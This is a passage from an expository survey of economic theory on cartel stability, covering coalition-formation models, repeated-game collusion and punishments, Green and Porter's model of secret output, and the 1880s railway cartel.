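| 3 | 110 | 121 |
| 4 | 119 | 142 |
| 5 | 133 | – |

A cartel of three is stable. A member earns 110 and would earn 109 if it left and the other two stayed, while an outsider earns 121 and would earn 119 by joining. No other size is stable. A third firm would gain by joining a cartel of two, and a member of a cartel of four or five would gain by leaving.

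D'Aspremont and colleagues proved that a stable cartel always exists in their model when the number of firms is finite. The proof starts with a single price-setting firm and adds members for as long as an outsider would gain by joining. A firm that gains by joining has no reason to leave, so each new cartel is internally stable. The process stops when nobody else wants to join or no outsiders are left.

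The same steps apply to the Cournot market, but they end immediately because a firm earns 225 alone and only 162 in a cartel of two. No firm joins another, so the "stable cartel" consists of one firm. The theorem is less trivial when the firms outside the cartel are price takers, because a firm then gains by taking account of its effect on the price, even if no other firm does.

A stable cartel may also be too small to affect the price much. In d'Aspremont and colleagues' example, the only stable cartel in a market of four or more firms has three members. Such a cartel raises the price about 10% above the competitive level in a market of five firms, but only about 0.02% in a market of a hundred. With infinitely many tiny firms, no cartel would be stable, since a member could leave without affecting the price.

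Currarini and Marini cite Shaffer (1995) for a case closer to Cournot's, in which the cartel sets its output first and the outsiders respond as Cournot competitors instead of taking the price as given. In the running example, each firm in a cartel of four earns 253, and the outsider earns 506. If one of the four left, the other three would still lead, and the firm that left would earn 225. The outsider would earn 405 if it joined. A cartel of four is therefore stable, and no other size is. The price is 52.5, compared with 45 in the Cournot equilibrium.

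As the number of firms grows, the share of firms in a stable leading cartel falls to just over half. With 100 firms, the cartel has 51 members. Leadership thus makes a large cartel possible where simultaneous choice does not, provided the remaining members keep the lead when one leaves.

### Leavers who look further ahead

The one-firm test assumes that the remaining members stay together after a departure, while the gamma-core assumes that they split up. Neither assumption depends on which response would be more profitable for those members. Ray and Vohra (1999), in *A Theory of Endogenous Coalition Structures*, use three Cournot firms to show that the remaining members' incentives can deter a firm from leaving. With the demand and cost of the running example, three firms in a cartel earn 675 each. A firm that left would earn 900 if the other two stayed together. But those two would earn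 only 450 each, and either could get 506 by ending their agreement. They would therefore split up, and the leaver would also earn 506. A firm that foresees this stays in the cartel, where it earns 675.

Bloch (1996), in *Sequential Formation of Coalitions in Games with Externalities and Fixed Payoff Division*, models firms that form cartels in sequence. The first firm in a fixed order proposes a coalition that includes itself, and the other firms it names accept or refuse in turn. If they all accept, the coalition forms and shares its profit equally, and the remaining firms continue bargaining. If a firm refuses, it makes the next proposal. Once a coalition has formed, nobody can join or leave it, so a firm can commit to staying out by forming a coalition of one.

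To solve the game for five firms, suppose the first firm has committed to staying out of any cartel. If the second firm stays out too, the last three would earn 169 each as a cartel but 225 each acting separately, so they stay separate and every firm earns 225. If the second firm forms a cartel with the last three, its members also earn 225 each, so the second firm is indifferent between the two choices.

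The first firm's decision depends on how the second would break this tie. If the other four would form a cartel, the first stays out and earns 900. If they would split up, it would earn only 225 outside, so it proposes a cartel of all five and earns 405. Both outcomes are equilibria, so Bloch's formula allows a cartel of either four or five firms.

With six firms there is no tie. If the first stays out, the other five earn more in a cartel than apart, so the first can rely on them to form one. Bloch shows that, in general, early movers stay out until just enough firms are left for a cartel to be profitable, which is the threshold of about 80% found by Salant and colleagues. The remaining firms then form the cartel, because if another stayed out, too few would be left for a profitable one.

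Bloch's model assumes equal sharing, but the result does not depend on it. In Ray and Vohra's 1999 model, the firms also bargain over shares, and each refusal delays the agreement. In *Lecture Notes on Binding Agreements*, Ray applies this model to Cournot firms and finds that all of them form a cartel if there are at most four. With five to ten firms, one stays out, and with eleven to eighteen, two do.

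Discounting breaks the tie in the five-firm market. A firm that proposes a cartel of four has to offer each partner only what that partner could get by refusing and making the next proposal itself. If the discount factor is δ, the proposer keeps 900/(1 + 3δ), which is about 227 when δ is 0.99. This is slightly more than the 225 it would earn by staying out, so it proposes the cartel. The first firm expects this, so it stays out.

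### Agreements that can break up again

In Bloch's game, a coalition lasts forever once it has formed. In Ray and Vohra's 1997 model, by contrast, any coalition can break up, but separate coalitions can never merge. All the firms start in one negotiating room. A group may leave for a room of its own, and part of that group may later leave again. Firms in the same room can make binding agreements, while firms in different rooms compete as Cournot sellers.

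A group leaves only if it would gain in the final arrangement, which must itself be safe from further departures. If other groups must also leave to reach that arrangement, they too must have a reason to do so. Ray and Vohra prove that for identical Cournot firms it is enough to check arrangements in which each group shares its profit equally. They work from the most divided arrangement to the least divided, because a group has to know which smaller groups are stable before it can decide whether to leave.

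For the running example, this gives:

| Sizes of the groups | Price | Profit of each firm, by group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 45 | 225 in all | Stable, since no group can divide further |
| 2, 1, 1, 1 | 48 | 162 in the pair, 324 alone | The pair splits up, for 225 each |
| 3, 1, 1 | 52.5 | 169 in the three, 506 alone | The three split up, for 225 each |
| 2, 2, 1 | 52.5 | 253 in each pair, 506 alone | Stable |
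| 3, 2 | 60 | 300 in the three, 450 in the pair | One of the three leaves, for 506 |
| 4, 1 | 60 | 225 in the four, 900 alone | Two of the four leave together, for 253 each |
| 5 | 75 | 405 in all | One firm leaves, for 506 |

Two pairs and a single firm are stable because if one pair split up, the other would too. A firm that left its partner would earn 324 if the other pair stayed together. But the members of that pair would then earn only 162 each, so they would also separate. With all five firms separate, the one that left first would earn 225 instead of the 253 it earned in its pair.

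The cartel of four again involves a tie. Its members earn 225 each, the same as they would if all five firms were separate, so none of them gains by causing a complete break-up. But two of them gain by leaving as a pair, because the other two then also stay together, and the result is the stable arrangement of two pairs and a single firm. The cartel of four therefore fails in this model however the firms resolve the tie.

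This makes it worthwhile for one firm to leave the industry-wide cartel. It knows that the other four will settle into two pairs rather than stay together or split up completely. That leaves three sellers, and the lone firm earns 506 instead of 405. Dividing the cartel's profit unequally cannot prevent this, because any of the five firms could be the one that leaves. The cartel would have to pay each of them at least 506, or 2,531 in total, but it earns only 2,025.

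Ray and Vohra found that, in markets of two to nine firms, the industry-wide cartel is stable with two, three, four or nine firms and unstable with five to eight. Currarini and Marini's survey lists five among the stable cases, but Ray and Vohra's own conditions rule it out. With six firms, a lone firm can again earn 506 by leaving, because the other five then split into groups of three and two.

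With nine firms, each earns 225 in the full cartel. If one left alone, the other eight would break up until the market had six sellers, and the firm that left would earn only 165. Four firms that left together would face a cartel of the other five and earn 225 each, so they would not gain either. The industry-wide cartel survives when the arrangements that would tempt firms to leave are unstable. Ray and Vohra suspected that stable and unstable cases keep alternating as the number of firms grows, but they did not prove it.

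They did prove that an industry of n firms always has some stable arrangement with at most 2√n − 1 sellers. A single firm gains by leaving a cartel of n firms only if there are fewer sellers than that afterwards. The limit is about 3.5 for five firms, which fits the three sellers found above, and 19 for a hundred firms. If firms can sign binding agreements, the model therefore allows far fewer sellers than firms, even where a single cartel is impossible.

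### Does free bargaining reach efficiency?

Economists commonly hold that if people can make binding agreements and nobody has private information, they will bargain until no gain is left. Ray and Vohra trace this argument back at least to Ronald Coase's 1960 article on social cost. The five firms seem to meet its conditions. They know one another's costs, can sign any contract and can divide a group's profit as they like. Yet in the 1997 model they end up as three sellers with a combined profit of 1,519, which is 506 less than they could earn as a single seller.

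Only the firms lose by this. The price is 52.5 instead of 75, and total surplus is 759 higher than under the industry-wide cartel.

The problem also arises outside Cournot markets. Ray and Vohra show that with three or more players, each with at least three strategies, there are games in which every binding agreement is inefficient, and small changes to the payoffs do not remove the inefficiency. They find a similar pattern in a model of a public good, where in many cases one group pays for the good and the others enjoy it without contributing.

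One objection is that the firms could negotiate again. Starting from two pairs and a single firm, they could return to the full cartel and split the extra profit of 506 equally. All five would gain, with the four paired firms earning about 354 each and the fifth 607.5. Ray and Vohra (1997) rule this out by assuming that coalitions never merge, and they acknowledge that, for this reason, their result does not entirely refute Coase's argument.

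In their 1999 paper, they accept that the outcome should be efficient if firms can renegotiate every agreement, but they ask what would support the fifth firm's larger share. That firm could demand 607.5 because it had already left the cartel. Once it has returned, one of the firms earning 354 could leave and expect 506. A firm's bargaining advantage may therefore last only while it stays outside, and the return to the full cartel may not last.

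Firms can do better in models that let coalitions grow. Porteiro, Pérez-Castrillo and Macho-Stadler, in *Sequential Formation of Coalitions through Bilateral Agreements*, study Cournot firms that combine through a series of two-party agreements. With linear demand and constant unit costs, the process always ends in an industry-wide cartel if the market starts with enough firms and they are patient enough. So even with binding contracts, whether firms reach their joint maximum depends on whether a firm can commit to staying out and whether groups that have separated can combine again.

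## Stability when the firms meet again and again

Firms that cannot sign a binding contract may still keep output low if they sell in the same market month after month, because rivals can respond the next month to a firm that cheats. Cournot came close to this idea when he attributed an owner's short-lived gain to a lack of forethought. The theory of repeated games shows how much forethought firms need to keep output low.

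Suppose the five firms choose their outputs simultaneously in every period, with no known last period, and each firm then sees what every other firm produced. A firm values one unit of next period's profit at δ today, where δ is the discount factor. If firms discount only because of an interest rate r per period, δ = 1/(1 + r). Patient firms have a discount factor close to 1.

### Threats that firms would carry out

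In a repeated game, a strategy is a plan that sets a firm's output after every possible history. A Nash equilibrium in such plans can rest on an empty threat. Suppose each firm plans to make 9 units per period, but 24 in every later period if anyone cheats. At 24 units each, the price is zero and every firm loses 720 per period. If the firms are patient and believe the threat, nobody cheats, so nobody has to carry it out. But if one firm did cheat, each of the others would do better to shut down than to follow the plan.

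Game theorists exclude such threats by requiring a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the strategies form a Nash equilibrium after every history, including histories that never occur if all firms follow the plan. To check this, MIT OpenCourseWare's *Application*, a textbook chapter on implicit cartels, uses the single-deviation principle, which requires showing only that after each history no firm gains by departing from the plan once and then following it again.

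### Returning to the Cournot output for good

The simplest credible threat is to stop colluding. Under a trigger strategy, each firm produces its share of the joint-profit maximum until some firm produces a different amount, and from then on every firm produces its Cournot output. *Optimal Collusion with Limited Severity Constraint* (Billette de Villemeur, Flochel and Versaevel, 2009) traces this approach to James Friedman's 1971 work. The threat is credible because the Cournot output is each firm's best response in every later period.

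In the running example, a firm that complies earns 405 in every period. A firm that cheats earns 729 once and 225 in every later period. Complying is at least as good if

405/(1 − δ) ≥ 729 + 225δ/(1 − δ).

A firm that cheats gains 324 today and loses 180 in each later period, so the condition becomes 504δ ≥ 324, or δ ≥ 9/14, about 0.643. Economists call this threshold the critical discount factor.

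For n identical firms, write M for a − c and set b = 1. Each firm earns M²/4n at the joint maximum, M²(n + 1)²/16n² when it cheats and M²/(n + 1)² in the Cournot equilibrium. The critical discount factor is the gain from cheating divided by the difference between the cheating and Cournot profits, which simplifies to

(n + 1)² / ((n + 1)² + 4n).

This is 9/17, or about 0.529, for two firms, and it approaches 1 as the number of firms grows.

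The same condition in terms of the interest rate is r ≤ 4n/(n + 1)². Five firms can sustain the joint maximum at any rate up to about 56% per period. If firms set output once a year and the interest rate is 10%, up to 37 firms can sustain it. Impatience alone is therefore a weak explanation for why collusion fails in a market like this one. The stability of collusion here depends much more on the assumption that every firm sees any cheating after one period.

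### What less patient firms can sustain

Firms below the critical discount factor can still agree on a smaller cut. Suppose each of the five firms cuts its output from 15 units by x. Each then earns 225 + 60x − 5x². A firm that cheats faces 60 − 4x units from its rivals, so it makes 15 + 2x units and earns (15 + 2x)². Its one-period gain from cheating is 9x², and it loses 60x − 5x² in each later period. Firms comply if

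9x² ≤ (60x − 5x²) × δ/(1 − δ),

which gives

x ≤ 60δ/(9 − 4δ).

A cut of 6 units takes the firms to the joint maximum, so they have no reason to cut further. The formula reaches 6 at δ = 9/14, the threshold found above.

Firms can sustain some joint cut in output at any discount factor above zero, because for a small cut x the gain from cheating is proportional to x², while the loss from a breakdown is roughly proportional to x. If each firm cuts by a tenth of a unit, cheating gains 0.09 and a breakdown costs almost 6 per period, so even very impatient firms comply. Repeated play with observed outputs therefore always sustains some Pareto improvement among the firms, although no joint cut survives in a single play.

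Firms can get most of the gain even when the discount factor is well below the threshold. At a discount factor of 0.5, each firm can cut output by about 4.3 units and earn 390, which is 92% of the way from the Cournot profit to the joint maximum.

### A short, harsh punishment

If firms punish a cheat by returning permanently to the Cournot output, the cheat still earns 225 in each period, which limits its loss. In 1986 the economist Dilip Abreu studied the harshest punishments that firms could credibly threaten. *A note on Abreu (1986)* (2005) quotes his description of a two-phase "stick and carrot" punishment. All the firms, including the cheat, produce a very large output for one period and then return to collusion. If any firm fails to take part, the punishment starts again.

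In the running example the firms can use 21 units each as the stick. Total output is then 105 units, the price falls to 15, and each firm loses 315. Two conditions have to hold:

- When the firms are colluding at 9 units each, cheating gains 324 today. It also replaces next period's profit of 405 with a loss of 315, a difference of 720.
- When the firms are punishing at 21 units each, the other four make 84 units and a firm's best response is 3 units, which earns 9. Departing from the punishment therefore gains 9 + 315 = 324. It also delays the return to collusion by one period, which again costs 720 next period.

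Both conditions require 720δ ≥ 324, or δ ≥ 0.45. The short punishment lowers the five-firm threshold from 0.643 to 0.45. The two gains from deviating are equal because they depend only on the distance from the Cournot output, and 21 is as far above it as 9 is below it.

The method also helps firms that are too impatient to sustain the joint maximum. If each firm produces 15 − x units when colluding and 15 + x when punishing, it gains 9x² by deviating in either phase, and its profit differs by 120x between the two phases. Each firm can therefore cut its output by up to 40δ/3 units. The table compares this with a permanent return to Cournot output.

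| Discount factor | Output of each, permanent return | Profit of each | Output of each, one harsh period | Profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14.3 | 264 | 13.7 | 296 |
| 0.2 | 13.5 | 302 | 12.3 | 349 |
| 0.3 | 12.7 | 337 | 11 | 385 |
| 0.4 | 11.8 | 367 | 9.7 | 403 |
| 0.5 | 10.7 | 390 | 9 | 405 |
| 0.6 | 9.5 | 404 | 9 | 405 |

### When one harsh period is not enough

One harsh period of punishment works well only if firms can absorb a large loss. *Optimal Collusion with Limited Liability* (Billette de Villemeur, Flochel and Versaevel, 2012) studies markets where something limits that loss, such as a price floor, a profit target set by investors, or the fact that prices cannot fall below zero.

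Suppose the five firms' lenders will not allow a loss in any period. The harshest punishment is then for each firm to produce 18 units, at which the price equals the unit cost and profit is zero. One such period costs a cheating firm 405 in lost profit, so it deters a gain of 324 only if δ is at least 0.8. A permanent return to Cournot output deters the same gain at a lower δ.

A longer punishment lowers the threshold to 0.5. For instance, the firms could make 18 units each for two periods and about 14.7 in the third before going back to 9. Extending this kind of punishment further cannot lower the threshold to 0.45, because a firm discounts later losses. Billette de Villemeur and colleagues connect this result with a study of petrol stations in Quebec. After the provincial government introduced a minimum price, price wars there became milder but lasted longer, and average margins hardly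 changed.

Even without a limit on losses, one harsh period may not be the best punishment. Abreu claimed that it was the harshest possible only for some parameter values. *A note on Abreu (1986)* explains that if the punished firms still expect a positive profit overall, they could threaten a harsher punishment that treats the cheat differently from the rest. The five-firm example meets this condition at a discount factor of 0.45, where the punishment and the collusion that follows are together worth an average of 9 per period. Delbono and Lambertini (2016), in *On Globally Optimal Punishments in the Repeated Cournot Game*, find that one period is best for large cartels but small cartels may need two.

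How much a better-designed punishment can help depends on the number of firms. A firm can always shut down and earn nothing, so no threat can make its future worth less than zero. With five firms, this means that no punishment can sustain the joint maximum at a discount factor below 4/9, or about 0.444. A single harsh period already sustains it at 0.45, so a better design could lower the threshold only slightly. With two firms, a single harsh period gives a threshold of 0.281 and the lower limit is 0.111, which leaves more room for improvement.

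The advantage of harsh punishments also depends on unit costs not falling with scale. *The suboptimality of optimal punishments in Cournot supergames* (Colombo and Labrecciosa, 2005) shows that with strong enough economies of scale, firms need less patience to sustain collusion under the plain trigger strategy than under Abreu's punishment.

### The number of firms

Both kinds of punishment require more patience as the number of firms grows. Cheikbossian and Mahenc (2018), in *On the Difficulty of Collusion*, give the patience threshold for a punishment of one harsh period as (n + 1)²/16n for up to five firms and (n − 1)²/(n + 1)² for six or more. With six or more firms, the punishment is as harsh as it can be without making a firm prefer to shut down for good.

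In the preliminary working paper *On Collusion and the Number of Firms*, Coleff and Rubbini (2025) argue that the threshold gives an incomplete picture of the incentive to collude. They hold the firms' patience fixed and ask how much the best sustainable agreement adds to each firm's profit, assuming that firms return permanently to Cournot output if one cheats. The results below use the demand and cost of the running example, and the percentages show the gain relative to the Cournot profit.

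| Firms | Threshold, permanent return | Threshold, one harsh period | Gain per firm at the joint maximum | Best sustainable gain per firm at δ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.529 | 0.281 | 113 (13%) | 90 (10%) |
| 3 | 0.571 | 0.333 | 169 (33%) | 124 (25%) |
| 4 | 0.610 | 0.391 | 182 (56%) | 123 (38%) |
| 5 | 0.643 | 0.450 | 180 (80%) | 112 (50%) |
| 8 | 0.717 | 0.605 | 153 (153%) | 76 (76%) |

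The gain per firm is greatest with three or four firms, depending on their patience. The percentage gain keeps rising with the number of firms, because adding firms reduces each firm's Cournot profit faster than its share of the collusive profit. Coleff and Rubbini see this as one reason some real cartels have many members, and they warn against assuming that entry always discourages collusion.

Their calculation covers only the benefits, not the costs of coordinating and monitoring a larger group, which they expect to rise with the number of firms. Whether a fifth firm makes a cartel more or less likely depends on those costs, so it cannot be determined from the theory alone.

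### Too many equilibria

Collusion is only one possible outcome of repeated play. Producing 15 units each in every period is still a subgame-perfect equilibrium, however patient the firms are. Under the folk theorem, sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any feasible set of average payoffs in which each player gets more than the minimum the others could force on it. For Cournot firms, that includes nearly every division of the maximum joint profit that gives each firm a positive profit.

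Repeated play can also sustain outcomes that are worse for all the firms than the Cournot equilibrium. Suppose the five firms each make 16 units and earn 160. Any one of them could earn 169 by cutting back to 13 units. But if they all expect such a cut to trigger one period in which each firm makes 21 units, followed by collusion, then at a discount factor of 0.45 none of them will cut back. Because the theory allows both this outcome and the joint maximum, it predicts very little by itself.

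The usual reply is that firms will pick the equilibrium that is best for them, which is plausible if they can talk. For identical firms, an equal division of the highest sustainable profit is an obvious choice, but unequal firms have no such obvious division. Firms colluding tacitly also have to arrive at the same plan without discussing it, and if they misread one another, one firm may take another's honest mistake for cheating.

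Another approach is to model how players choose among equilibria. Safronov (2025), in *Strategic Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, describes joint work with Bruno Strulovici in which two players occasionally meet and can change their behaviour if both agree. For one class of two-player games, this leaves essentially one outcome, in which each player's payoff is proportional to what it could gain by deviating from cooperation. The result does not extend to five firms, but it gives a testable prediction.

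### A known last period

If the firms know when the market will close and there is only one Cournot equilibrium, the threat of future punishment cannot sustain collusion. In the last period no punishment can follow, so every firm produces its Cournot output. In the period before that, the firms know they will produce their Cournot outputs next whatever they do now, so they produce them now too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier period, however many there are.

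One reply is that firms rarely know which period will be the last. They may believe that the market could close after any period, and they can include this chance in the discount factor. If the interest rate is 5% per period and the market has a 10% chance of closing after each one, a unit of next period's profit is worth 0.9/1.05, or about 0.86, today. That is well above the threshold of 0.643, so collusion can be stable even though the market will eventually close.

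The conclusion that collusion fails when everyone knows the end date also depends on the single-period game having only one equilibrium. With a fixed cost of 300, the five-firm market has 25 equilibria, and a given firm earns 600 in some of them and nothing in others. The firms can then plan to keep any firm that cheats out of the market in the final periods. This threat is credible because the plan for those periods is itself an equilibrium, so collusion can survive for a time even with a known end date.

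A further reply assumes that firms ignore small gains. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, mention 1983 work by Drew Fudenberg and David Levine that links equilibria of endless games to approximate equilibria of long finite ones. Cheating in the last of 100 periods gains a firm 324, which averages about 3 per period over the whole game, less than 1% of the collusive profit. A firm that judged its plan as a whole might ignore this gain. In the last period, however, 324 is 80% of that period's profit, so a firm that reconsiders then has a strong reason to cheat.

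### Forgiving a cheat

Farrell and Maskin raise a different objection, that all the firms would gain by not carrying out the punishment. After one firm has cheated, each of the five would earn 225 per period if they returned permanently to Cournot output, but 405 if they resumed colluding. If they expect to resume colluding, the threat of returning to Cournot output no longer deters anyone. Abreu's punishment has the same weakness, because every firm would rather skip the harsh period.

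This objection is a problem for the view that firms settle on the best equilibrium by negotiating. Farrell and Maskin point out that firms that can negotiate an efficient plan at the start can also negotiate after someone has cheated. They call an equilibrium weakly renegotiation-proof if no continuation it prescribes, after any history, is better for every player than another continuation it prescribes. Always producing the Cournot output passes this test, but the trigger strategy does not.

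Collusion can survive renegotiation if the punishment hurts the cheat and benefits the other firm. Suppose two firms make 22.5 units each and earn 1,012.5 each. If one cheats, it must produce nothing for one period while the other makes the monopoly output of 45 units and earns 2,025. The injured firm therefore does not want to cancel the punishment. The cheat could earn 506.25 by making 22.5 units during the punishment, but the punishment would then start again. If δ is at least 0.5, the cheat will accept the punishment, and neither firm will want to cheat on the original agreement.

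The threshold of 0.5 is slightly below the 0.529 that two firms need with the trigger strategy, so in this case allowing for renegotiation doesn't make collusion harder to sustain. Their joint profit is 2,025 even during the punishment, so no alternative plan could make both better off. *The Repentance Strategy* describes Paul Segerstrom's similar scheme from 1988, in which the firm that cheated pays a penalty over several periods before both firms return to collusion. In a large class of repeated Cournot duopolies, this scheme sustains an equal division of the monopoly profit wherever the trigger strategy does.

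If two patient firms can renegotiate, there is a limit to how unequally they can divide the profit. In Farrell and Maskin's linear Cournot duopoly, an equilibrium is weakly renegotiation-proof only if each firm receives more than a ninth of the maximum joint profit. Under a stronger test, which also excludes any equilibrium that is worse for both firms than some other weakly renegotiation-proof one, the minimum rises to about a quarter. When the firms set prices instead of quantities, the minimum is nearly a third even under the weaker test.

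With more firms, it is harder to find a punishment that the others want to carry out. *Renegotiation in the repeated Cournot model* (2005) shows that, with linear demand and nine or more firms, an equal division of the monopoly profit fails one version of the test for several firms, however patient they are. With the running example's demand and cost, nine colluding firms earn 225 each. If one cheats and has to stop producing, the other eight can make at most 60 units in total and still earn 225 each. But a firm facing 60 units can make 15 units and earn 225, as much as it earned from collusion, so the punishment does not deter cheating. With five firms, the other four can make up to 65 units in total and still earn their collusive profit of 405 each, while the cheat can earn at most about 155 by producing anyway.

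The same work finds that as the number of firms grows without limit, each firm can sustain at most four times its Cournot profit, and the price tends to the Cournot price. Renegotiation is therefore a serious obstacle to collusion only in markets with many firms.

Farrell and Maskin doubted that their test was right for more than two players, because a full test would also have to allow smaller groups to renegotiate, as in the theory of coalition-proof equilibrium. They also describe rival definitions under which renegotiation does less harm. In Peter DeMarzo's version, any player can insist on going back to the original plan, and in many two-player games patient players can then sustain nearly everything they could without renegotiation. Firms that collude tacitly may be in a similar position because they don't meet to agree to forgive, although they didn't meet to agree on the punishment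 either.

### A cartel that faces outsiders

The calculations so far assume that every firm takes part. Cheikbossian and Mahenc study a cartel whose members punish one another, while one outsider plays its best response in every period. They assume the cartel maximises its joint profit taking the outsider's output as given, so Salant and colleagues' result implies that it gains only if it has more than four members.

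With a sixth identical firm in the running example, each firm earns about 165 in the Cournot equilibrium. If five firms form such a cartel, each makes 6 units and earns 180, while the outsider earns 900. A member that cheats makes 18 units and earns 324. A return to Cournot output would lower its profit by only about 15 per period from the cartel level, so the trigger strategy deters cheating only if δ is at least 0.907.

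A harsh punishment lowers the threshold much more here. If the five members each make 19 units for one period, the price falls to 25, the outsider produces nothing and each member loses 95. This lowers the threshold to 0.524. In Cheikbossian and Mahenc's model, where the outsider has lower costs than the members, smaller cartels need less patience than larger ones.

The cartel can do better by cutting output less. If the five members keep to 9 units each, the outsider's best response is 22.5 units, and each member earns 202.5. A member that cheats earns 248, so even the trigger strategy sustains this arrangement once δ reaches 0.55. The members earn more and need far less patience than when they make 6 units each, because the outsider expands less when it expects them to produce more.

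This outcome assumes that the coalition moves first, which requires a commitment that repeated play can supply. If the five members cut output further together, each could earn about 25 more for one period. But if the outsider then came to expect deeper cuts, each member would earn 180 per period afterwards instead of 202.5. Members with a discount factor above about 0.53 would therefore keep their outputs unchanged.

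Repetition can also make the cartel of four in the five-firm market profitable, although it only broke even in a single play. If each member makes 11.25 units, it earns 253 instead of 225, and the trigger strategy sustains this at a discount factor of 9/17 or more.

Smaller groups can gain only if the outsiders also restrict their output. In *Insider's Dilemma*, Cesi and Ferrarese (2015) show that a merger of any size can be profitable in a repeated Cournot market with stick-and-carrot strategies. In their equilibrium, each outsider produces just enough to be better off than before the merger, and each merging firm gains more than each outsider. The free-rider problem disappears only because the outsiders have in effect joined the collusion.

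## Secret output, unequal costs and entry

The results on repeated play mostly assume identical firms that see one another's outputs in a market no new firm can enter. Real firms often hide their sales, have different costs and attract new rivals when prices are high. Economists have used each of these facts to argue that collusion will fail, or at least fall well short of the joint maximum.

### Stigler on secret cheating

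In *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964), Stigler assumed that firms want to maximise their joint profit and asked what stops them. He answered that agreements are hard to police, because firms usually have only indirect evidence that others are secretly cheating. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares these firms to a gambler who suspects a loaded die. Losing 20 rounds out of 50, when chance alone would give 15 losses, could be bad luck, but losing 400 out of 1,000 is much harder to explain that way.

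Stigler considered firms that give secret discounts. If there is a 1% chance that a rival hears about any one discount, a firm that gives discounts to 100 customers has a 63% chance of being found out, and one that gives them to 1,000 is almost certain to be. Firms will therefore cheat by offering discounts to a few large buyers. Their rivals can then infer the cheating only from lost customers, and some customers switch sellers even when no firm cheats.

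Stigler calculated how much business a firm could take from each rival before the losses looked suspicious. With five sellers and customers who stay with their usual seller 95% of the time, the limit is 11.4% of the firm's average sales if there are 20 customers and 1.9% if there are 400. Stigler also predicted that collusion would work best against governments that open sealed bids in public, since every bidder then learns what the others offered.

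Stigler thought the best remedy for cheating was to fix market shares and inspect output, because a firm that cannot increase its share gains nothing from a discount. Legal cartels used this method widely, but it is riskier for illegal ones because it leaves traces in output records and may require payments between firms. A cartel with weak enforcement has to keep its price close to the competitive level so that firms gain little by cheating.

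### Price wars without cheating

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, model this problem in a repeated Cournot market. Each firm knows its own output and the market price, but not its rivals' outputs. The price also depends on random changes in demand that no firm observes, so a low price may mean that a rival has produced too much or that demand was weak.

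The firms agree on an output, a trigger price and a length of time, and then follow a simple rule:

1. In normal periods, each firm produces the agreed output.
2. If the market price stays at or above the trigger price, the next period is also normal.
3. If the price falls below the trigger, every firm produces its Cournot output for a fixed number of periods, whatever happens to the price in the meantime.
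4. The firms then return to the agreed output.

Let π be a firm's expected profit in a normal period, π_c its Cournot profit and F the chance that the price falls below the trigger in a normal period. If Cournot output lasts T − 1 periods, the firm's expected discounted profit is

π_c/(1 − δ) + (π − π_c)/(1 − δ + (δ − δ^T)F).

The first part is what the firm would earn by playing Cournot forever, and the second is the gain from collusion. An extra unit of output raises π for the firm that makes it but also raises F by lowering the price. The rule is an equilibrium if these two effects cancel at the agreed output and no larger change in output is profitable.

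Suppose the five firms in the running example set output weekly, with a discount factor of 0.998, and that random shocks typically move the price by about 3% in either direction. The firms can sustain 9 units each if they respond to any price below about 70.6 with a price war, in which they all produce the Cournot output for ten weeks. A firm that produced a tenth unit would earn an extra 35 this week, but would raise the chance of a price war from 2.4% to 6.3%. Since a price war costs each firm about 1,440 in future profit, the tenth unit has an expected cost of about 56, which is more than the firm would gain from producing it.

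Price wars happen in this equilibrium after about 42 normal weeks on average, even though no firm cheats. Each firm knows that weak demand caused the low price that starts a war. It joins anyway because the others will produce their Cournot outputs, and its best response is to produce its own. If the firms overlooked low prices whenever they believed everyone had complied, nothing would deter cheating in normal weeks.

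Secrecy reduces profit even though nobody cheats. In this example the firms average about 370 a week, compared with 405 if they could see one another's outputs. They would do slightly better by making 10 units each, averaging about 374, because each firm would gain less by cheating and they would need fewer price wars. Green and Porter cite a similar general result, that the best agreement of this kind does not use the monopoly output.

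Greater uncertainty about demand makes collusion much less profitable. If shocks typically move the price by 10%, no trigger price can sustain 9 units each if price wars last ten weeks. The firms can sustain 12 units each, but they then spend over 40% of the time in price wars and earn about 303 on average.

In Green and Porter's model, recurring price wars keep a cartel together. Stigler and others had interpreted such wars as a sign that cartels keep collapsing, and some people concluded that governments did not need to intervene in these markets. Because of their model, Green and Porter rejected this inference.

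### The railway cartel

The Joint Executive Committee was a cartel of American railways that carried grain and other freight from Chicago to the Atlantic coast in the 1880s, before the United States had a federal law against cartels. It set official freight rates and gave each railway a share of the traffic. Porter (1983), in *A Study of Cartel Stability*, used 328 weeks of data to test whether rates moved because the railways switched between colluding and competing, or only because demand and costs changed.

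Porter estimated one equation for the demand for rail freight and another for the rate, allowing the rate to be higher in collusive weeks. Because trade-press reports of cheating seemed unreliable, Porter also estimated from the data which weeks were collusive. Porter rejected the hypothesis that no switches took place. Mariuzzo and Walsh repeated the analysis in *Commodity Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880–1886* (2013) and classed 246 of the 328 weeks as collusive, compared with 203 in the press reports. They estimated that rates were about 68% higher in collusive weeks and shipments about 37% lower.

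Even in those weeks the cartel may not have maximized joint profit. The estimates suggest that a 1% increase in rates reduced shipments by only about 0.9%. A single owner would have raised rates further, because revenue would have risen while the railways carried less grain. But the estimate is too imprecise to be sure.

Porter's test shows that collusion came and went, which fits both Stigler's theory and Green and Porter's. To tell the theories apart, economists have looked at what set off the price wars. *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee* (Ellison, 1994) compares Green and Porter's theory with Julio Rotemberg and Garth Saloner's, in which firms lower the collusive price during booms because cheating is most tempting then. The estimates gave some support to Green and Porter's theory. Ellison also found little evidence that price wars followed unusual changes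 in the railways' market shares, which might have indicated cheating.

Mariuzzo and Walsh likewise found that unexpected shocks mattered and unusual market shares did not. They present this as support for Green and Porter, but the direction of the effect fits the theory poorly. In Green and Porter's model, bad news about demand triggers a price war, whereas this cartel was more likely to break down after the price of grain in New York turned out higher than traders had expected. Mariuzzo and Walsh suggest that each railway saw a boom from which it had not profited and could not tell what its rivals had done. Such mistrust is plausible, but it isn't the mechanism in the model.

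Other work points to causes outside the model. *Cartel stability and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880-1886* finds that the entry of new railways and unexpected demand shocks helped to explain cuts in the official rate. *The JEC Revisited* (2009) attributes breakdowns to the railways' heavy debts, and notes that a cartel of express companies, all of them creditors, had none in the same period. A comparison of two cartels is weak evidence, but debt could make firms value immediate cash more than future profit.

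### What better information could achieve

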